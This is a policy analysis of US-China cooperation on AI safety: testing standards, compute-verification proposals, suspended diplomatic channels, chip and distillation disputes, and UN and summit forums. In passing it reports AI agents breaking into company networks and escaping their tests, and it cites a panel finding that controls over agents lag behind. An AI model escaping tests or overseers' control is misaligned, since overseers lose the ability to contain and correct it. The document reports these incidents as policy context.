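Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and technical reports on new models. They read the documents in the original languages, marked 430 passages, and sorted these by the risk or approach to governing AI each discussed. Two of the researchers then judged how far the countries' views overlapped.

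| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
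| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agreed more about the risks than about what to do about them. They agreed most on fairly ordinary problems, such as systems that don't work as they should. Their agreement was only moderate on dangerous capabilities and weak on disclosing information, which a testing standard and an incident notice would both require.

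Similar wording shows that people in both countries have thought about a problem, so a delegation can propose discussing it without first explaining why it matters. But the two sides may want different things. In the American documents, outside audits were desirable partly because the auditors would be independent. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, presented them as an option for companies that couldn't do the testing themselves. If both sides endorsed "external auditing" in a joint text, a Chinese company with a large testing department could reasonably conclude that it didn't need an auditor.

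Wording can also match because one side has read the other's work. A Tencent white paper referred to American evaluations, so its writers knew about them, but this doesn't show that the company or the Chinese government had adopted them. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, which cannot make commitments for the government.

On the American side, the weakness is that federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 passages, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some American interests to survive changes of president, including an interest in setting technical standards. They also acknowledge that they didn't formally measure how consistently different researchers sorted the passages, and that the subjects on which the two sides agree may not be the most valuable ones to discuss.

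Their recommendations assign subjects to different channels. Governments would discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security and ways to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and American and Chinese companies would work together on labelling AI-generated content. Track-two groups would discuss newer ideas, such as registering models that use more than a certain amount of computing power. This division makes sense even if some of the overlap ratings are wrong, because a standards body can make progress on product reliability without waiting for a summit.

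### Thirteen people's ratings

Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from track-two talks or AI safety. They rated each of the 12 subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance of meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks. Kimmel took some of the subjects from a list by Siddiqui and colleagues and others from coverage of the new dialogue.

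Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two subjects, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software, above 50 per cent for feasibility, which presumably means above the middle of the scale. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading subjects were chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

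Xiao also favours starting with misuse by non-state actors, which gives Kimmel's ranking a little support because it shows that at least one well-placed Chinese expert shares his first priority. She suggests that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI.

The two groups in the survey probably differed because they had seen different kinds of talks. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". People who saw such agreements fail may doubt a promise even when they like its wording. Track-two participants meet people who have chosen to attend and don't have to secure a commitment, so they see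 experts agree more often than they see governments agree. They also saw the subjects as more urgent, perhaps because they work on AI risk.

The groups may also have had different meetings in mind. For a talk on biological tests, a former official might imagine several agencies arguing over what to disclose, while a scientist might imagine two teams comparing methods. The officials may be wrong to be pessimistic, since most of their experience comes from disputes that predate AI agents breaking into companies' networks.

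Thirteen people are too few to settle this. If seven officials' scores for a subject add up to 20, the average is 2.9, just below the middle of the scale. If one official changes a 3 to a 5, the average rises to 3.1. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every subject, which is better evidence than any single score, though the same few people produced all the scores.

Kimmel also found all 13 through personal contacts or referrals, and people who know a former diplomat now working on AI safety may take such talks more seriously than others. Some of the other evidence comes from the same circle. Siddiqui co-led the document comparison and the paper on cooperation between rivals, and gave comments to Guest and Williams. These works often point to the same subjects, but they do not independently confirm one another.

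### Three levels of ambition

Talks on the same subject can lead to very different promises. The examples in this table concern a model that might be able to shut down a power grid.

| Level | What the two sides would do | In Bessent's speech of 10 November? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | Each tests its own models and tells the other what it has learned about testing | Yes |
| Agreed standards | Both require developers to meet the same testing standard before release | No |
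| Verified limits | Neither trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power, and each can check the other | No |

The Straits Times reported that Bessent promised to "exchange best practices" for testing models before release. An exchange would not require either country to change its own practices or adopt a common standard. The dialogue he described also includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). His position had changed little since September, when Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks".

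After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", in remarks quoted by Frudd. If he meant rules that both countries would adopt, he was going further than Bessent. But he also said he would oppose regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment uses the name **"safety in parallel"** for an approach in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two exchange lessons. The best argument for it in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) is that neither side has to trust the other or wait for it to act. Each also benefits when the other makes its AI safer, because an AI accident can cross borders. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but a technical conversation will often show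 whether those officials have thought hard about it. Sheehan thinks Washington could learn from China too, since Beijing introduced compulsory registration and testing without dramatically slowing innovation.

He would probably welcome a technique that made even an adversary's model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Favouring techniques that add much more safety than capability is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is hard to apply because the two have no common scale. A small improvement in a model's ability to attack computer networks could matter more than a large improvement in how politely it responds.

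The main obstacle is competition. Either government could learn to test a dangerous model properly and still skip the test to stay ahead, and Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough. He also insists that China must not be able to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. Such a trade is harder to prevent because the two governments have held the dialogue within their trade talks, where bargaining is normal.

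**Agreed standards.** In his Caixin essay, Abiri says the logical next subject after the incident channel is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The best argument for a common standard is that it protects careful companies. An American developer that spends two months testing a model may lose customers if its Chinese competitor doesn't, but neither loses much if both have to test. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and she thinks the two sides could move closer together on testing before release, among other matters.

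The main obstacle is enforcement. Washington can't require developers to submit their models for testing, and Beijing's compulsory assessments mostly concern online content and data. Even if both governments changed their laws, each would have to take the other's word that its companies had run the tests. Bucknall and colleagues add that governments and companies often use standards bodies to advance their own interests. The two sides could start with the reliability of ordinary commercial products, where a bad standard would do less damage, but that would leave the most dangerous abilities until later.

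**Verified limits.** Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A, in which the two countries would declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029. The best argument for such a limit is that testing may come too late if the most capable systems are dangerous even before release. A government that fears losing the race will stop training them only if it can verify that its rival has stopped.

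The main obstacle is that nobody can yet check compliance reliably. If the two countries limited the computing power that anyone may use to train one model, inspectors would have to establish that there were no secret data centres, that the declared chips had done only what the records showed, and that nobody had altered the records. Bucknall and colleagues write that methods for checking the use of chips are at an early stage, and suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup. Inspectors might also learn how a data centre protects itself, and a country that helped write the checking software could hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance.

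A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time as developers learned to do more with less. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have already been very inventive with far less computing power than Americans have. Beijing may also refuse any limit that would keep it behind.

Research on verification could begin well before either government is willing to accept limits. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, which helped them make progress on arms control. Bucknall and colleagues think similar research on AI is suitable for rivals, because proving how much computing power a company used does not make its model more capable. They suggest developing the verification software openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, to make a backdoor harder to hide.

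They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knows in advance how much the others can see. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar at one small data centre, using chips that neither country considers secret.

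## Disputes that interrupt the talks, and the case against talking

Governments sometimes stop talks about shared dangers to protest against something else, as China did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. American and Chinese engineers could therefore plan a joint inspection in detail and still never carry it out.

### What China stopped in 2022, and what restarted it

On 5 August 2022 China cancelled three series of military talks and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, according to its foreign ministry's statement *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). None of the eight had caused the dispute that led to this. One of them, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings, is meant to prevent accidents between the two countries' ships and aircraft. Six of the eight have a reasonably clear restart date.

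| Talks or cooperation | Restart | Time since 5 August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Biden and Xi agree in Bali to resume, November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defence policy | Meeting at the Pentagon, January 2024 | 17 months |
| Illegal drugs | New working group meets in Beijing, January 2024 | Nearly 18 months |
| Maritime and air safety | Meeting in Honolulu, April 2024 | 20 months |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Charter flight to China, mid-2024 | About 23 months |
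| Regional military commanders | Video call, September 2024 | 25 months |

The military meetings had stopped even earlier. The two sides held defence policy talks in September 2021, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024), and maritime safety talks that December, according to Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. Each series then paused for about 28 months.

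Most of this restarted only after Biden and Xi intervened. They revived the climate talks in Bali, then agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to resume military contacts and cooperation on drug control. The two countries' top officers spoke the next month, the first senior military contact since August 2022 (Arab News, *US-China conclude two days of military talks in Washington*, 2024). Kuramitsu's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (2024) describes the meetings that followed as carrying out the leaders' decision.

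Restarting suspended talks can also require a concession. When China agreed to resume cooperation on drug control, the United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its trade blacklist. The Beijing Academy of AI is on the same blacklist, so if China ever suspended the AI talks, the academy's removal would be an obvious thing to ask for in return for resuming them.

Such talks are a convenient target for Beijing because cancelling them costs Chinese companies nothing and annoys American officials, who had said publicly how much they wanted the military contacts. None of the eight measures concerned trade. Washington also interrupts diplomacy, as when Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of the Chinese balloon.

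It's hard to tell how much harm the gap did. Clark cites a Pentagon count of more than 180 coercive and risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, but that count begins before Pelosi's trip. American officials noticed safer Chinese behaviour for several months before the maritime talks resumed, which suggests that instructions from the top mattered more than the meetings.

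### Chips, distillation and access to models

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tried to close a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, but they had been renting them in data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Even chips already installed can need a new authorisation if the data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer.

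American politics strongly influenced the rule. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as eager to look strict after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

Beijing responded more sharply to US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors than it had to an earlier chip measure in June, when the Commerce Ministry urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). This time the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry said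 the rule went against what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

But China didn't cancel the summit or withdraw from the AI dialogue. Its account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI risks and didn't mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing may have held back because it considers Trump its best protection against further controls, as Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggests in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China can also put more pressure on Washington by restricting rare earths, metals that many industries need, than by cancelling a meeting. After Washington extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China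 imposed sweeping controls on these metals, and both governments shelved their measures within weeks.

The rule may still have affected the AI talks. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said the dispute could affect them. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of Hutong Research said talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thinks Beijing sees infighting in Washington and doesn't know whom it can talk to. That would help explain why no November round is publicly known, though neither government has given this as the reason.

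The previous dispute was over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones. It also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Twelve days after the agencies' accusation, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, and Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

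The dispute over distillation makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety testing. An evaluator tests a model by sending it thousands of varied questions and studying the answers. A company collecting training data does much the same, so an American developer would have trouble telling a Chinese safety test from distillation. But the two governments could also discuss distillation as a safety problem, because a copied model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

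American companies also restrict who may use their models. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse service to companies majority-owned by Chinese ones, even if they were based elsewhere. The 2026 accusation partly concerns ways around such terms, including premium subscriptions that the Chinese developers allegedly bought in bulk and shared among their teams. Export law, meanwhile, has loosened. The November chip rule removed a Biden-era control on the parameters of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce the Biden rule that contained it. As long as access depends largely on companies' terms, a diplomat can't promise a Chinese institute permission to test a model without the developer's agreement.

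### The American case against talking

Kimmel favours talks but also sets out the objections of unnamed Americans who don't. Behind these objections is a broader view that the United States should try to win its competition with China instead of managing it. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House committee on China, argued for this view in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024.

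The critics Kimmel describes say Beijing gains from long negotiations because little changes while they last. There is some evidence for this. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit, and CNA quotes him saying, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." But he did this to protect the summit, not the AI dialogue, and his administration still issued the remote-access rule that week. The US is not known to have delayed any measure for the AI talks. Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk and do nothing. On AI, Washington is at least as open to the charge of delay, since Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails.

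Kimmel and others also complain that Beijing defines important terms differently, and the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries show that it does. That is a good reason to write definitions before making promises, but people discover these differences by talking, so it is a poor reason to avoid talks. The two governments did publish the same sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, although they left "human control" undefined.

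Other critics worry about what China would learn from the talks. Guest and Williams support unofficial talks but rule out several subjects for this reason. However, if the FBI and its partners are right, Chinese developers obtained American models' abilities by opening accounts, not through talks. Delegates who keep to the safer subjects would add very little to what China can learn that way.

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow, according to VOA. He still believes that talking could help both governments understand the risks.

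### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The critics' best evidence is China's record on keeping commitments. The most relevant case is from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (quoted by Kimmel).

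The promise allowed ordinary spying. Chinese military hackers could have stolen the design of a fighter's engine for the air force without breaking the promise. If the state company that builds China's fighters then used the design in an airliner, the theft would have helped a business, but Washington would have had to prove that this was the intention from the start.

At first the record looked good. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. In October 2015, however, its competitor CrowdStrike had reported attempted break-ins at seven American technology and drug companies, the first a day after the presidents' announcement. The two findings are compatible, because a steep fall can still leave some attacks and each company saw only part of the total.

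By 2018 American officials had concluded that China was breaking its promise. In March the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese hacking of American companies continued, but he was also making the case for tariffs, which is a reason for caution. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, though he also said that attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general called the campaign a violation. China denied the charges. The indictment is stronger evidence than the trade report because it describes specific break-ins, but the men never stood trial.

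People disagree about why the attacks fell. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. It also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which would have curbed officers who hacked for private clients. The work may also have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect. In that case, part of the apparent decline came from security companies missing attacks that were still happening.

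American pressure may also have contributed. FireEye found the steepest drop in the summer of 2015, when Washington was openly preparing sanctions over hacking and Beijing was preparing for Xi's visit. The agreement was probably one of several causes that reduced commercial hacking for two or three years, and the threat of sanctions may have mattered more than the wording.

This supports the critics on any AI promise that would require China to give up something valuable and would depend on intent. A pledge not to distil American models "for unfair advantage" would probably fail in the same way. An incident notice is different, because the government giving it would be reporting an accident that it also wants contained. The 2015 case also shows that outsiders can sometimes check a promise, because security companies counted the break-ins without inspecting anything in China.

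Farm purchases are a more recent test. Before the Shenzhen summit, American officials said that China had not yet fully honoured its pledges, according to CNA. Guo replied that China was already buying more and wanted tariff cuts on its own goods before committing to further purchases. Each side can blame the shortfall on the other's failure to reciprocate.

### The Chinese case against talking

Chinese officials and scholars, in turn, suspect that Washington uses safety to justify a technological blockade. Kimmel cites a state media commentary that makes this charge. In Concordia AI's summary, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts talks on high-risk subjects but warns that "AI security" should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", helps explain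 the suspicion, because a Chinese official hears the same word when Americans propose safety talks and when they cite national security to restrict chips.

Bessent has given the charge some support. On 20 November he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. This view treats American superiority as a safety measure in itself, which no Chinese negotiator could accept.

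On the other hand, the worst known accidents of 2026 involved American models, so American concern about agents that escape their tests can hardly be an excuse invented against China. The incident channel would not stop a Chinese company from training or selling anything. The blockade is also incomplete, because China may buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. Bessent says that China has ordered few because it wants to build its own chips, though he has an interest in that explanation.

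Kimmel notes that Beijing may also suspect that Washington would use safety rules to preserve its lead. A limit on computing power could have that effect. Bessent's remark in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" is unlikely to have eased that suspicion.

But the dialogue includes no such limits, and Trump's position fits the theory poorly. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared they would make the United States lose its lead. If he believed that safety rules would preserve that lead, he would have reason to press for them. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, has not treated safety as a trap either. Before the May summit, he called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off.

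### What keeps a dialogue going

Xiao Qian thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers narrow talks where the two countries clearly share a risk. A narrow technical remit makes it easier to agree on an agenda, but there is little evidence that it protects talks from being cancelled. The maritime safety meetings are among the narrowest and most practical forms of military diplomacy, and China cancelled them anyway. When officers met again in 2024, they resumed their routine of reviewing specific encounters at sea and in the air, under an agreement more than two decades old. An AI working group with a settled routine could probably restart as easily, though it would still need permission to do so.

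Linking the AI talks to trade gives both governments a reason to keep attending. In 2022 China stopped talks on defence, crime and climate but did not restrict trade with the United States. In 2026 the AI dialogue, which trade officials lead, went ahead twelve days after the distillation accusation. These are only two cases, and China also had summits to protect in 2026, but they suggest that the link would help keep the talks going during a dispute over Taiwan.

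The AI dialogue's link to the trade talks would help much less in a dispute over chips, which now seems the more likely kind. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. The new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, also meets that month, and a bill already before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions would probably cross a "red line" for Beijing. If China responded by leaving the trade talks, the AI dialogue would stop too. Kimmel wants export controls to stay in the economic channels so that the AI dialogue can deal with safety. Separating the two would protect the AI dialogue if the trade talks collapsed, but it would also remove Beijing's commercial reason to attend.

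The two governments could reduce that problem by keeping the political dialogue within the trade talks and giving the incident channel to a separate technical office. Bessent and He could still discuss AI, and the office could keep exchanging notices if their meetings stopped. No one has tried this with AI. The nearest precedent, the US-Russian centres for nuclear notices, has a good but imperfect record.

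Unofficial channels have the best record of continuing. Brookings and Tsinghua held several rounds of talks in the two years after Geneva, when officials did not discuss AI. Sarah Beran says unofficial meetings also helped restore the military contacts cut in 2022. But scholars can't send an authenticated warning about a runaway AI agent, and sanctions can make it harder for them to travel and meet.

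For now, the dialogue depends mostly on both presidents wanting good relations. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that regular summits are worth holding if they create institutions that can settle more disputes without the presidents. The incident channel cannot yet do this.

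## What the United States and China do in multilateral forums on AI

The United States and China also meet in multilateral forums. Most of the texts that these forums adopt are non-binding, so a government gives up little by signing one. A refusal is more informative, because the government annoys the host by rejecting a text that would have barely constrained it.

### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States and China both signed its declaration. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the declaration covered risks to privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic misuse and loss of control. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States joined the governments' statement and China did not. Siddiqui and colleagues think this shows the limits of the agreement reached at Bletchley.

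At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and China reversed their earlier positions. China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, not including the United States or Britain. The two seem to have refused for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the text offered too little on global governance, while Vice President J.D. Vance used the summit to argue that governments worried too much about safety.

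Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that 86 countries initially backed the declaration and that it contained no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91 countries and international organisations. The declaration calls for "further international cooperation" (AI Impact Summit, 2026), but White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

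Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text would have bound the United States, so its different responses to them may be due to their wording. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and the Paris statement's title contained words close to both. The New Delhi declaration stressed growth and national sovereignty, which the Trump administration likes.

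### Two General Assembly resolutions in 2024

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, and China co-sponsored it. The resolution, adopted on 21 March 2024, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, adopted on 1 July, and the United States co-sponsored it. That resolution asks countries to help developing nations build their AI skills and infrastructure. No country asked for a vote on either.

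Each sponsor included some of its own concerns. The American text encourages safeguards throughout the life of an AI system, while the Chinese text favours a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing can cite when it complains about chip controls. Neither covers military AI. General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, but each government co-sponsored the other's resolution that year.

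### Conferences on military AI

A separate series of conferences, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military uses of AI, which the resolutions omit. Both countries joined a short call to action at the first conference, in The Hague in February 2023. At the Seoul conference in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", but China did not.

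Two months later in Lima, a reporter raised the blueprint with Jake Sullivan. Under the blueprint, humans should have control over *informing and executing* nuclear decisions. The Lima commitment omits those words. This supports the idea that China objected to the wider wording rather than the principle, though Beijing may also have disliked a text that American allies had drafted.

At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. When Bessent described Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI that November, neither country had signed the most recent REAIM text on the subject.

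### How the UN panel and dialogue work

In September 2024 the UN's members decided to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting to discuss AI governance. They settled the details a year later in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, UN staff can't serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The experts review existing research and publish one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, they may describe evidence that AI agents escape control, but they can't tell the United States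 to regulate the companies that build them.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments don't have to approve the summary line by line, so a point's inclusion doesn't mean that any state accepted it.

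Neither body can make rules, inspect companies or settle disputes, and neither may address military AI. The resolution gives them no new budget, so they rely on existing UN resources and any donations.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be closer to a negotiation. Its co-chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue both bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among unnamed experts, who noted that only one more meeting of the Dialogue is certain.

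### The American vote against the panel

The UN General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote in August 2025. The Trump administration could have demanded a vote and opposed it, as it did with another resolution at the same meeting. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegation demanded a vote on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, then cast the only vote against it.

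In February 2026, the United States voted against the General Assembly's appointment of the 40 experts to the Panel. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against them. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee.

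According to the Inquirer, the delegate said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. This objection is weak because the panel has no authority. She also complained that the selection was not transparent, which is a stronger objection because the experts' reputation depends on how they were selected. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

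The UN's published account of the meeting lists the four states that opposed or abstained, but not the 117 that voted in favour. China almost certainly voted yes, since it was not among the four and its delegate asked the experts to make capacity-building a "core issue". American allies were on the same side as China. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and a group that included Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea.

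### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states were entitled to attend, and Tanner and colleagues write that they all did, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, along with more than 60 ministers.

The United States sent working-level officials. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and asked everyone to focus on capacity-building, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

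Jia added that digital sovereignty means a country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to take sides. Kratsios had also appealed to sovereignty in New Delhi, where he told countries that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning the best technology available and offered American loans and technical volunteers to help them buy it. Both governments were defending poorer countries' freedom to choose while promoting the products they hoped those countries would adopt.

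The Panel presented a preliminary report under its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel estimated that the United States accounts for about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. Bengio and Ressa made no recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

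Concentration on that scale affects what other governments want from the UN. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the Dialogue largely as a discussion of the gap between the two leading powers and everyone else. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building is also China's stated priority, so China finds a receptive audience at the UN.

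People in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed about how well Geneva had gone. Some thought it gave developing countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The co-chairs' summary offers some support for both views. It calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, which poorer countries lack, but doesn't oblige anyone to provide them.

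### China's action plan and the organisation in Shanghai

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan has 13 points, on topics including data centres, open-source software and safety testing, and supports the UN's new panel and dialogue. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference.

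That autumn, Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, after Trump had flown home. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported his view that the proposed organisation could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community".

Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Xi gave the opening speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in person, with the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand in the audience, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). China's representation in Geneva was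 less senior, with an ambassador speaking on the same theme.

The organisation will be independent of the UN, although its members promise to uphold the UN Charter. China's foreign ministry still describes the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guterres accepts that the two can coexist. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But he also said that a handful of countries must not govern AI, and an organisation with its headquarters, main sponsor and treaty records in China could come to resemble what he warned against.

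Its planned work is closer to development aid than to regulation. According to the Russian business site Klerk, the work includes technology exchanges, joint research and training, and help in aligning national strategies. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the conference chair called on countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models. No published account of the agreement describes a power to enforce those safeguards.

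Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more an exercise in "optics" than a clear commitment, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. They seem to be wrong about Africa, since the Arabic news site Arab48 counted ten African countries among the 29, about a third. Their point about Western countries is stronger. In October, the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo relayed a report from Brussels that China had invited the European Commission to join, but no EU country had signed by then.

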